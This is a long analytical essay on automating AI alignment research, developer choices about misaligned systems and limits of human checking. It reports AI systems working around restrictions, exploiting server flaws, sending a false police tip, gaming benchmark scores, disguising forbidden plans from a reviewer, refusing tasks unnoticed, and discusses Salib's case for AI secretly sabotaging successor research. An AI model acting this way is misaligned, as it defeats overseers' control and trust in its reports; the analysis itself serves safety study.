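So legible problems currently seem to delay developers by weeks or months. Dai's effect is probably real, but small for now. It could grow under the law Amodei proposes, which would let regulators block training as well as release when they judged the risk unacceptable. Legible problems would then delay developers for longer, so solving them would save more time on the way to stronger systems.

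### What would developers do with a misaligned system?

How much alignment speeds things up depends on what the developer would do with a misaligned near-human system. It could shelve the system, use it anyway, or use it under heavy restrictions. The table compares these choices with having an aligned system. It assumes the same amount of work as the earlier arithmetic (five years on capabilities and ten on alignment) and uses made-up values for the speed-ups $c$ and $s$.

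| System | $c$ | $s$ | Superintelligence arrives after | Alignment work done by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 5 | 5 | 12 months | 50% |
| Misaligned, and the developer shelves it | 2 | 2 | 30 months | 50% |
| Misaligned, and the developer uses it regardless | 5 | 2 | 12 months | 20% |
| Misaligned, and the developer restricts it heavily | 3 | 3 | 20 months | 50% |

A developer that shelves the system can still use weaker AI, so it works about twice as fast as it would without AI, which is roughly today's speed-up. Compared with shelving the system, using an aligned one brings superintelligence forward by 18 months. Half of the alignment work is done by then in either case, but legislators and everyone else who can't work faster have 18 months less.

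If the developer would have used the misaligned system anyway, aligning it does not change the date, though the date might move a little if people also checked less. Alignment mainly lowers risk. It raises the share of alignment work done from 20% to 50%, because the system no longer withholds or spoils safety research. It also removes the danger from the near-human system itself, which might otherwise try to escape control or pass hidden aims to its successor.

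Heavy restrictions, such as cutting off internet access, allowing only certain tasks, or having people approve each step, slow the work. Lifting them for an aligned system brings superintelligence forward by eight months in the table. But the developer could instead hold capabilities research at $c = 3$ and let the aligned system do alignment research at full speed. Superintelligence would then still take 20 months, and 83% of the alignment work would be done by then.

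The developer's choice depends on whether it believes the system is aligned. If a scheming system passes every test, its developer will use it as freely as an aligned one. The developer is then in the third row of the table but thinks it is in the first. A training method that only makes a system look aligned therefore speeds things up as much as real alignment would, without making the system safe. Dai's argument has a similar central weakness, since leaders respond to the problems they can see.

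### How aligned are today's models?

Developers already assign a lot of research to models they know are imperfectly aligned. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development in August 2026, up from none in February. "Led" means Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company.

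Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes some of the imperfections. Claude models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of their own tools. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the hacking incidents it had reported in July and September.

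Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that when a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a server script and used it to finish the calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was working through example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample text and did not mean to deceive anyone. Most of the behaviour was what Anthropic calls persistence, where a model works around a restriction when it should stop. Many cases began with an unclear or impossible task.

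None of this requires a hidden aim, so it is a milder fault than scheming, but a system with this fault still doesn't reliably do what people want. It is also a problem in an AI researcher, because many of a laboratory's rules exist to protect people from the AI. Training seems to be part of the cause. In September Anthropic wrote that it was working to fix or remove training environments that reward misaligned behaviour, and called the matter "unsettled science".

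Claude Mythos 5 showed more serious behaviour when the UK's AI Security Institute asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately left internet access on and that the model was running without its usual safeguards against hacking. That rate is therefore not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary research, but the result does suggest how much developers rely on barriers around the model when its own restraint fails.

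These barriers are improving. Anthropic has built a classifier that screens for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them before they happen and alerts a person. Anthropic also says that in tests its new safeguards stopped every case in the October report, though it already knew about those cases. New kinds of misbehaviour may take longer to notice. Haiku sent the false tip on July 18, and Anthropic didn't find it until September 28, ten weeks later. Gangwar also reports that the company now waits 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. Unless detection has become much faster, two weeks is a short time to find this kind of fault.

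Today's models therefore don't meet the premise of an aligned system, and developers use them under moderate restrictions. If near-human AI were misaligned in similarly visible ways, developers would probably treat it the same way. Suppose there is a 10% chance they would shelve it, a 50% chance they would use it anyway, and a 40% chance they would restrict it heavily. With the numbers in the table, aligning the system would then bring superintelligence forward by five months on average and raise the expected share of alignment work done before superintelligence arrives from 35% to 50%. If shelving is much more likely than 10%, aligning the system would bring superintelligence forward by more.

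### Would an aligned system slow things down itself?

An aligned system might also slow development. It could warn its developers about a planned successor, advise them to halt, or decline to build a system whose alignment it could not vouch for. Anthropic has written that models able to build their own successors might prove "sufficiently wise to halt development" if they could not solve the alignment problem. It does not argue that this is likely, and it also raises the opposite possibility, that small misalignments compound as models build their successors.

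*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), by the law professor Peter Salib, argues that a more capable AI threatens the AI that builds it for the same reasons that it threatens people. This challenges the standard view, found for example in If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, that an AI able to improve itself probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. Salib's argument is that training can leave a system with goals other than the ones its designers specified. An AI trained to make paper clips might come to value bending metal, while its improved successor, trained on the same objective, finds that casting is more efficient and comes to value that. The first AI would then have built a stronger competitor for metal that doesn't share its goal.

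Whether this reasoning stops an AI depends on the order in which three abilities appear: recognising the risk, improving AI, and aligning the improved AI. Salib expects them in that order. Recognising the risk should come first because anyone building a more capable agent has to understand that it may find unexpected ways to pursue its goals. Alignment should come last because there are many more ways to build a capable AI than a capable and aligned one. AI would then go through a period when it could improve itself but had good reason not to. Salib predicts that progress will level off at around human ability, at least if the AIs have any influence over it.

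Salib's argument has gaps. An AI could run faster on more chips without changing its goals. Salib answers that this would take a lot of conspicuous work in the physical world and might change the AI's behaviour anyway, but developers are already adding chips as fast as they can. The first systems to improve themselves could also be ones that don't care about preserving their goals.

So far, AI has not shown significant reluctance to help build its successors. Salib found that GPT-4 could readily explain the danger that one AI poses to another, yet two years later Claude's share of research at Anthropic rose from nothing to a quarter in six months. This shows that an AI can know the argument and still help build its successor. It does not refute the prediction, which concerns AIs that have stable goals and a say in whether they help.

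Unlike Salib's AI, an aligned system would worry about the successor on people's behalf, for the same reasons as its developers. In principle, it would hold back from building the successor only when people needed it to, because it could go ahead if it knew how to align the successor. Salib makes the same exception for an AI that has solved alignment.

In practice, developers can override a refusal. They can retrain the system until it complies, go back to an earlier model, or split the work into pieces that each look harmless. Salib points out that people could also push AI to superhuman levels themselves. An aligned system could refuse openly, but if it resisted retraining or secretly sabotaged the project, it would no longer be aligned in the sense used here. Salib imagines AIs corrupting research teams' data and adding bugs to their code, and counts this as a possible way to save humanity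 from itself. Less welcome versions of this behaviour already occur in tests. Anthropic describes models that acted on their own motives against a user's instructions, for example by hiding a code change or mislabelling a transcript. Developers have good reason to train this behaviour out, but doing so might also make models less willing to refuse openly.

Warnings are easier to reconcile with human control, but they work only if developers listen. Salib notes that an AI has a selfish reason to delay its successor, since developers tend to stop running obsolete models. Developers who are unsure that the system is aligned can't tell an honest warning from a self-interested one, and commercial pressure gives them a reason to assume it is self-interested. Evidence that people can check would be much harder to dismiss. For instance, if the system showed that a planned successor deceives its evaluators,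 it would make an illegible problem legible. Dai sees AI advisers as one source of hope because they could do this.

Judging by events in 2026, such a discovery might delay the successor by weeks or months. That is shorter than the 18 months the table shows alignment saving when the developer would otherwise have shelved the system. It could still offset much of the eight months saved by lifting heavy restrictions. Such discoveries would slow development much more if a rule obliged developers to stop until they had resolved a well-supported warning.

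## Can AI speed up alignment research as much as capabilities research?

An aligned near-human system would do alignment research willingly, but people would still have to judge the results. Developers also need to judge such work to automate it, because they train AI by rewarding good attempts and correcting bad ones. How much AI can speed up alignment research ($s$) compared with capabilities research ($c$) therefore depends largely on how easily people can tell good work from bad in each field.

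### Three kinds of research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work has a single number to improve, such as how accurately a model predicts internet text. Ordinary empirical science, such as biology or physics, takes more judgement, because people must decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means. But new experiments and mathematical checks keep correcting those judgements, and experts often end up agreeing. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, people can evaluate a claim only by thinking and arguing about it. His main examples are philosophy and forecasting, where people have a much weaker record of settling questions. Carlsmith counts Einstein's relativity as ordinary science, even though it required great conceptual insight, because physicists could test its predictions.

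Much capabilities research can be scored on benchmarks. A developer changes the training method, runs a benchmark and sees whether the score went up. Alignment researchers can measure some things too, such as how often a model cheats on its tests, but they can't safely test what they most want to know, which is how a very capable system would behave when it could do serious harm. Much of their work is ordinary science. For example, researchers trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in other ways. Other alignment work is conceptual, including working out which dangers to expect, developing approaches that nobody can test yet, and deciding whether a large body of evidence shows that a system is safe. Experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so it is unclear whose judgement an AI should learn from.

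An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose capabilities research is 50% work with a score, 45% empirical science and 5% conceptual work, while alignment research is 20%, 50% and 30%. AI makes work with a score 10 times as fast, empirical science 4 times and conceptual work 1.5 times. Amdahl's law, extended to three kinds of work, then gives the first row of the table. In the second row, a chip shortage means AI makes empirical science in capabilities research only 2 times as fast. In the third, AI also makes conceptual work 4 times as fast.

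| Case | $c$ | $s$ | $s/c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of chips, little help with conceptual work | 5.1 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Chips limit capabilities experiments | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Chips limit capabilities experiments, and AI is good at conceptual work | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 |

Carlsmith thinks alignment experiments often need much less computing power than capabilities experiments, in which case the shortage of chips holds alignment research back less. That could change if researchers had to repeat the expensive initial training of large models to find out what makes them scheme. None of the rows reaches 2, the ratio needed in the earlier calculation if alignment takes twice as much work.

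Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that companies also want AI to design products and cure diseases, where success is also hard to measure, so they will spend money on the general problem of evaluating such work. But the solution may come too late if developers automate capabilities research before the other sciences. Mistakes are also more serious in alignment research, because a developer that wrongly declares a superintelligence safe may not be able to try again, as it could after a failed training run.

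### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

The natural place to begin automating alignment research is with problems where solutions can be scored. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. People will face this problem if they have to supervise AI smarter than themselves. In the experiment, a language model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) stood in for the people, and one with four billion stood in for the smarter AI. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better.

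The score is the share of the performance gap that a training method recovers:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{student with weak teacher} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{student with correct answers} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% after training on correct answers, a method that gets the student to 70% scores 0.5.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and scored 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then scored 0.97 within five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace but could read the others' findings and code. The researchers gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas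 and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the two researchers.

One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.78, estimates how far to trust each of the teacher's answers. It prompts the untrained strong model for its own answer in several ways, uses that answer where the teacher seems unreliable, and trains the student on the corrected answers. Wen and colleagues could understand and check such methods in far less time than they would have needed to invent them. This supports Leike's old claim that evaluating an alignment idea is easier than having one, at least for ideas of this kind.

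The comparison with people favours the agents, because the researchers were tuning known methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many attempts as they liked for scoring, so they could use the test scores to improve their methods. Their results on new tasks are therefore more informative. For these, the researchers took the agents' two best methods and adjusted only their settings. One scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code, which was still about twice as good as the best human-tuned method. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code, because it relied on the strong model's untrained judgement, which is much poorer for code.

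The researchers then tried the 0.78 method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. They tested only this one idea, and they suspect that they asked for the model's opinions too crudely. But they also concluded that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data used to develop them, and a method that works only on a four-billion-parameter model doesn't help align a successor.

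The agents also gamed the score in ways the researchers had not predicted. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some agents trained a model many times with different random starting points and kept the luckiest result. Others worked out the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. When the researchers added safeguards, the agents found new tricks. Limiting the number of attempts helped only when the limit was around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

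The researchers were able to catch these tricks and disqualify the results because the problem had correct answers to compare with. Anthropic acknowledges that the problem is unusually well suited to automation and most alignment problems are much less tidy. It chose this one partly because a general solution could help with the rest. If a weak teacher can reliably bring out a strong student's full ability, people could use the same methods to train AI on conceptual work that they can judge only roughly. The failed test on Sonnet 4 suggests that such a solution is still some way off.

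### Ten failures with benchmarks

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) extended the approach to ten problems that already have public benchmarks. The problems include deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how someone measures success) and following harmful instructions hidden in a document. For each problem, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train the fault out of a small open model.

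An agent read earlier research, proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any results, so it could not invent a justification afterwards. It could then train a model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A second AI read the code and rejected any method that copied behaviour from a stronger model or used the benchmarks' own data. The score was the geometric mean of the improvement on three to five benchmarks, so it was zero if any one of them did not improve. Methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions did not count.

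The agents' best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, doing worst on sycophancy and best on reward hacking. For all ten problems, the top method also improved the model's result on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held up when another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour in conversation.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the problems. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. They cost about $4 an hour in AI usage, and the people cost $150 an hour. In Anthropic's summary, the agents close 85% of the gap on deception and the people 20%, but the human figure is an average over all the proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The people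 also had no chance to test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest but as a case for dividing the work, with people choosing what to measure, agents searching for methods and people refining what the agents find.

In a fairer comparison, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a human researcher's idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no clear difference. All the agents had read the same survey of published research, so even those choosing their own direction could draw on human ideas. But for problems like these, an expert's advice on where to start no longer seems to add much.

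A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping to score higher by chance, much as the models in Epoch AI's experiment had done. In others, an agent disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported. The monitor relied partly on agents writing down their intentions as they reasoned, so a system that tried harder to hide its intentions might evade it.

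In a test closer to the real plan, Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet had closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of all ten problems, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet's best solution used only about 2,400 training examples.

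This is the most direct evidence so far that an AI can help align its successor. But Sonnet's target was the same audit used to measure its success, while Anthropic's own training has to address many other faults. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks. The two models are only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and humans could still supervise Opus 4.8.

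Chen and colleagues themselves give a reason why $s$ may fall behind $c$ as models improve. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each one took half an hour to train and little time to score. Some faults in stronger systems may appear only occasionally, and only after a model has worked on its own for days, so each test would take many long runs. Feedback on capabilities is usually easier to get. Agents also have no score to improve on a new fault until somebody notices it and builds a benchmark.

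### How honest researchers could reach the wrong verdict

The evidence so far shows that AI can greatly speed up alignment work that can be scored. But a developer ultimately has to judge whether the next system is safe to use. Four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) that automated research could get this judgement badly wrong even if no AI involved is scheming.

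Bowkis and colleagues imagine a series of AI agents, each more capable than the last. People and copies of the current agent study the next one and produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that it is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the next agent is deployed and helps assess the one after it. The process could fail because an agent sabotages it or because nobody finds a way to align the next agent. The researchers focus instead on a third possibility, in which the research looks convincing but contains serious errors that nobody notices. This would undermine the earlier arithmetic, which assumed that people can tell when the alignment work is finished.

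The danger comes from tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people systematically misjudge. One is deciding what an experiment on a small, safe model implies about a powerful one. Another is combining many pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason. Scientists have made such misjudgments before. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light was carried by a substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory led physicists to abandon the idea. They could correct the error because they kept testing their theories. With a superintelligence, people might discover their error only when it causes a catastrophe.

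Suppose a new agent has a 20% chance of being a schemer. Researchers write ten papers on it, each using a test that an honest agent always passes and a schemer passes half the time. The agent passes all ten. If the tests are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 1 in 4,000. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how such agents behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that lets a schemer pass every test. The chance of scheming is then about 1 in 40, a hundred times higher. Passing ten more tests based on the same theory would barely change that figure, though anyone who took all twenty to be independent would put the risk at about 1 in 4 million.

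Human researchers also share theories and biases. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI, because copies of one model have the same training and will tend to make the same mistakes. Training on human approval also removes only the errors that people notice. Some mistakes may be ones that no reviewer would think to look for. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file that the tested model can read, and so reveal that it is a test. There will also be far more research to review, and it may eventually rest on arguments that people can't follow.

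Current models already show some of the behaviour that could lead to a convincing but false safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of a set of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of cases. People can usually catch such behaviour today, and it does not prove that such an assessment is likely. Bowkis and colleagues do not estimate how often one would occur.

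The argument is also weaker for the first few agents in the series, because developers get feedback from using a system while it is too weak to do irreversible harm. For instance, Anthropic learned a good deal from the unauthorised actions it found in October, though it found some of them late. Agents from different developers could also check each other's work. That would help with errors that come from one model's training, but less with errors in the theories and training data that all the models share.

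Developers have two broad ways to make AI better at these tasks. They can train it on similar tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over, but they then need a way to tell whether it did. Or they can use AI to help people judge the work, an approach called scalable oversight. In a debate, for example, two AIs argue opposite sides until a person has to decide only one narrow point. This works best when a conclusion follows from a chain of steps that are each either right or wrong. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a safety assessment combines uncertain and overlapping evidence, which no existing method handles well.

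### Is there an AI both useful enough and safe enough?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the plan for a more basic reason. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a merely human-level AI could not solve the alignment problem, and that an AI smart enough to solve it would be too dangerous to trust unless the problem had already been solved. They accept that weaker AI could help people understand what happens inside a model, but they don't consider this a plan for aligning one, just as knowing what happens inside an atom is not a plan for a reactor that won't melt down.

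If Anyone Builds It's *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* adds a second argument, that the solutions people have discussed tend to require a much deeper understanding of intelligence, on which scientists have made little progress in seventy years. An AI capable of gaining that understanding would also be capable of strategy and deception, and people would be very unlikely to tell its honest solutions from traps. Noticing flaws in its proposals would not be enough, because developers who keep asking for new ones until they can't find anything wrong may end up with one too complicated for them to judge.

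Carlsmith challenges both halves of the dilemma by arguing for an intermediate step. He expects that any AI able to escape human control could also do alignment research as well as top experts. So somebody will probably have a system with this skill for a period before anyone loses control, although they will still have to get it to use the skill honestly.

Near-human work is also easier to check than superhuman work. Carlsmith compares checking it to a detective judging an alibi. The detective believes a detailed, consistent story partly because an ordinary suspect would struggle to invent one. A superintelligent suspect could invent one easily, so the detective could not rely on the same story. Evaluators can likewise judge a near-human AI's research using both the work itself and what they know about the AI.

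Carlsmith proposes automating the empirical part of alignment research first, then using it to find better ways of checking the conceptual part. Agents could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find them. They could also test whether physicists from other fields can use a model to reproduce recent string theory results that the model has not seen. These experiments would show how far people can trust AI-assisted judgement in fields they don't understand. He is cautiously optimistic that building the near-human researcher requires no major conceptual advance, although he thinks building a safe superintelligence does.

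*IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, a critical review of the book, proposes a different middle way, which is to build AI that is superhuman at predicting but weak at steering events towards a goal. Without giving such a system aims of its own, people could ask it what would happen if they trained a model in a certain way. The reviewer is about 75% confident that people already have the ideas needed to reach moderately superhuman AI safely and mainly lack the evidence to identify the right ones. But most commercial effort now goes into agents that pursue goals over long periods, which makes the reviewer's option harder to keep open.

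The two Anthropic studies are evidence against the strongest version of the dilemma. AI systems that people can still supervise have done useful alignment research, some of it better than experts managed in the time they had. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that they mean the problem of finding a solution that still works when a system is far more capable than the people who built it, not lowering a sycophancy score on a small model. Neither study tested whether a solution would work on such a system.

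The disagreement is therefore about whether alignment needs a few deep insights or a lot of ordinary work. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, an essay by a Harvard computer scientist, argues for the second view, on which safety would come from many overlapping protections. On this view, near-human labour is more useful than Yudkowsky and Soares allow. But the essay also questions whether an AI scientist will simply solve the problem. AI abilities develop unevenly, so by the time a system is an expert safety researcher, companies will already be using powerful agents in risky settings. Good research can also take years to reach the systems that need it. Experts knew in 1996 that MD5, a widely used computer security algorithm, had weaknesses, but many systems were still running it in 2020. Such delays lower the effective value of $s$ even if the research itself goes very fast.

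Carlsmith thinks people would have two options if Yudkowsky and Soares are right. They could decide never to build superintelligence, or they could first make human researchers more capable, for instance by running detailed copies of human brains on computers. Even then, he thinks near-human AI could help by producing evidence that the problem is that hard.

### Does alignment carry over to successors?

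The replies to the dilemma mostly rely on aligning AI in small steps. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay written in answer to the book, argues that the first near-human systems would only have to align something slightly more capable than themselves, not a superintelligence. That is roughly the problem people faced in building them. They could reuse the method that aligned them or invent a better one, and each successor would do the same.

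Conitzer objects to this chain on the grounds that building a fully automated alignment researcher would be people's last piece of alignment work. He argues that once people start it and step back, nothing they do later can change whether the first system is aligned with humanity. The one exception he considers is a system that could faithfully simulate human beings and so, in a sense, consult them, which is not feasible today. He also observes that in the last two years AI models have shown several new kinds of safety failure that people apparently did not foresee, so anyone who had stepped back two years ago would have left no instructions for dealing with them.

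Conitzer doubts that it would mean much for people to keep reviewing the work at every stage. He gives the example of a judge deciding on bail who sees that a computer program has labelled the defendant high-risk. Experienced judges tend to defer to such programs, even though the programs are simple and the decision is familiar. A reviewer facing a superhuman system's argument about an even more capable one would be in a much weaker position. The last generation of AI systems that people can really check is therefore especially important, and they have a reason to spend as long as possible on it.

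Conitzer's either-or is too strict if a system can be nearly aligned and the remaining faults shrink over time. A simple model shows when that would happen. Let $m_n$ be the size of the misalignment in generation $n$, $g$ the factor by which the next generation inherits it, and $e$ the new misalignment that each round of training adds:

$$m_{n+1} = g\,m_n + e.$$

If $g$ is below 1, old faults fade and total misalignment settles at $e/(1-g)$. With $g = 0.5$ and $e = 1$, it settles at 2 regardless of its starting value. If $g$ is above 1, faults accumulate. With $g = 1.2$ and the same $e$, misalignment that starts at 1 reaches about 32 after ten generations. Even the first case is not necessarily safe, because misalignment has no natural unit and a fault of constant size becomes more dangerous as systems become more powerful.

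There are reasons to expect either value of $g$. A more capable researcher can put more work into checking its successor and may find better tools for it, which lowers $g$. The weak-to-strong experiment gives this some support, because the students ended up much better than their teachers. But they learned to give more accurate answers, which is not the same as learning better aims. $g$ could also be higher, because training can hide a fault instead of removing it. Zvi warned in 2023 that punishing an AI when its misbehaviour is discovered teaches it to deceive, and that testing whether people can read its internal workings may teach it to disguise them. Chen and colleagues mention research showing that training a model to behave more consistently can strengthen its existing bad tendencies. They also had to reject methods that fixed one of their ten failures but made another worse.

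Alignment could also fail all at once. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to interfere with its own training. All the earlier research that assumed agents couldn't do this would then fail together, even if the agent were only slightly better than its predecessor at everything else. If each handover has a 2% chance of producing a secretly misaligned successor, the chance of at least one such failure in ten handovers is 18%. With a 5% chance per handover, it is 40%.

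People can lower these risks by making fewer handovers and checking each one for longer. Nobody has yet measured whether $g$ is above or below 1. Measuring this would require several generations in which each model aligns the next and people independently grade the results. The only published step is from Sonnet 5 to an early version of Opus 4.8.

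## How much alignment work would a lead buy, and would developers spend it that way?

Making fewer handovers and checking each one for longer takes time, and a developer with close rivals may not have much. One source of time is its lead, which is how long its nearest rival needs to reach its present level. The developer could stop making its AI stronger for that long without falling behind, and use the AI for alignment research instead. Lukas Finnveden estimated in a 2023 piece how much research this would produce.

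### Finnveden's calculation

Finnveden imagines a cautious group of developers that keeps up its pace until any further advance would carry a significant risk of an AI takeover. It then stops capabilities research completely and uses all its computing power to run AIs that do alignment research until its competitors catch up.

Finnveden measures the AI's work in tokens, the word fragments a language model produces one after another. The group trains its model for a year on a quarter of the AI chips that existed in early 2023. The same chips can then run enough copies to produce about 20 million tokens a second. He assumes that 100 tokens achieve as much as a human researcher does in one second, and that the AI produces them in ten parallel streams of ten tokens each. Each stream runs at 50 tokens a second.

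Ten tokens take a fifth of a second at that speed, so an AI researcher works five times as fast as a person. It also works 24 hours a day instead of about eight, which triples its advantage. In one calendar month it does 15 months of human work.

Finnveden calculates the number of researchers from the total output. Dividing 20 million tokens a second by 100 gives 200,000 researcher-seconds of work every second. He divides this by 15 and, with slightly less rounded inputs, gets 15,000 researchers. Each month of lead would therefore provide the work of 15,000 human researchers for 15 months.

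The last step seems to contain a mistake. The 15 includes the factor of three for working around the clock, but the 200,000 does not, so the factor drops out of the total. Counting tokens directly avoids the problem. One AI researcher uses ten streams of 50 tokens a second, so the number that can run at once is

$$\frac{20{,}000{,}000}{10 \times 50} = 40{,}000.$$

His less rounded inputs give 46,000. With 40,000 researchers working for 15 months, each month of lead equals 50,000 years of human research, nearly three times the published figure.

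Finnveden also considers a larger model, trained with 1,000 times as much computing power in four months instead of twelve. Developers usually split extra computing power between a bigger model and more data, so this model would be only about 32 times as large, and the chips that trained it could run far more copies. He calculates that this would provide 100 times as many researchers. That total would rise further if the group could also keep making its AI more productive without making it more dangerous.

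### Changing the inputs

Finnveden says he more or less made up the figure of 100 tokens, and the hardware figure is almost four years old. If the total capacity of the world's AI chips has kept growing at the 3.3-fold yearly rate given earlier, it has risen roughly 90-fold since then. By the same reasoning as for the larger model, a quarter of the chips could now run about nine times as many researchers. But AI agents often reason at great length before producing anything useful. If one researcher-second of work takes 1,000 tokens instead of 100, the increase slightly more than cancels that gain.

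The table shows the corrected calculation for a three-month lead, with one input changed at a time. The last column is the number of researchers multiplied by the time each one works.

| Case | AI researchers at once | Months of human work by each | Total in researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnveden's published figure | 15,000 | 45 | 56,000 |
| Corrected figure | 40,000 | 45 | 150,000 |
| Lead of six weeks | 40,000 | 22.5 | 75,000 |
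| Ten times as many tokens for the same work | 4,000 | 45 | 15,000 |
| Alignment gets 5% of the computing power | 2,000 | 45 | 7,500 |
| People can check only 1% of the output | 400 | 45 | 1,500 |

Three months is a realistic lead for an American developer over its closest American rival. Mathur reports that Amodei estimates American models are generally six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The lead over models that anyone can download may be shorter. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (2026) cites a September estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that the leading closed American models were just over four months ahead of their open competitors.

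The totals don't distinguish between having less time and having fewer researchers. Losing half the lead halves how far any line of research can get, because some steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Losing most of the computing power leaves fewer researchers with just as much time, and they duplicate less of each other's work. If progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers ($\lambda = 0.5$ in Ord's notation), cutting alignment's share to 5% would still let alignment research run at 22% of full speed. That loss is severe, but much smaller than it appears in the table.

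It also matters when the group stops. Finnveden points out that it has to stop at the last capability level it can be confident is safe, which may be well below the last level that is actually safe. Its AI researchers would then be weaker and achieve less per token. How much they achieve also depends on whether people have already done a lot of alignment research, so that the AI has well-defined problems to work on when the pause begins.

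### How much can people check?

Finnveden's own list of problems with the calculation includes human supervision. If alignment methods rely on people to check the AI's work, there may be too few people, or they may be too slow. The number of people can be put into a formula:

$$W = L \times \min(\sigma N,\; h r).$$

Here $W$ is the amount of alignment research that people can rely on, and $L$ is the lead in months. $N$ is the number of months of human work the AI could do in one calendar month if it used all the computing power, and $\sigma$ is the share of that power used for alignment. $h$ is the number of human supervisors, and $r$ is the number of months of research each supervisor can check in a calendar month. The smaller of $\sigma N$ and $hr$ limits how much research people can rely on from each month of the lead.

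In the corrected calculation, $N$ is 600,000. Suppose the developer has 300 supervisors and each can check a month of research in one working day, or about 20 months of research a month. A careful reviewer might spend about a day on a paper that took far longer to write. Together the supervisors check 6,000 months of research a month, which is 1% of what the AI can produce and gives the last row of the table. Giving alignment 5% of the computing power instead of all of it would not change the amount checked, because the AI would still produce five times as much as the supervisors could check.

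Slow human review causes a separate loss. An AI researcher in this calculation does a month's work in two days. If it then has to wait three days for a person to review the work before continuing, each round takes five days. A three-month lead then has room for 18 rounds instead of 45, however many supervisors the developer hires.

Some research needs much less checking than this. When a computer can score the results, as in Anthropic's experiments on training methods, people can concentrate on the best few methods and on signs of cheating. AIs can also check each other's work, and people can examine a random sample. But a sample is only useful if people can recognise bad work. Finnveden imagines AIs inventing new programming languages and writing huge programs in them, and a person having to judge a debate between two AIs about whether one line creates a security hole.

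Human overseers already miss much simpler things. An article carried by the trading platform Webull describes a case disclosed by Anthropic in which Claude agents refused parts of a task and their human operators didn't realise until a manual review three days later. At the speed Finnveden assumes, an AI researcher would do a month and a half of work in those three days.

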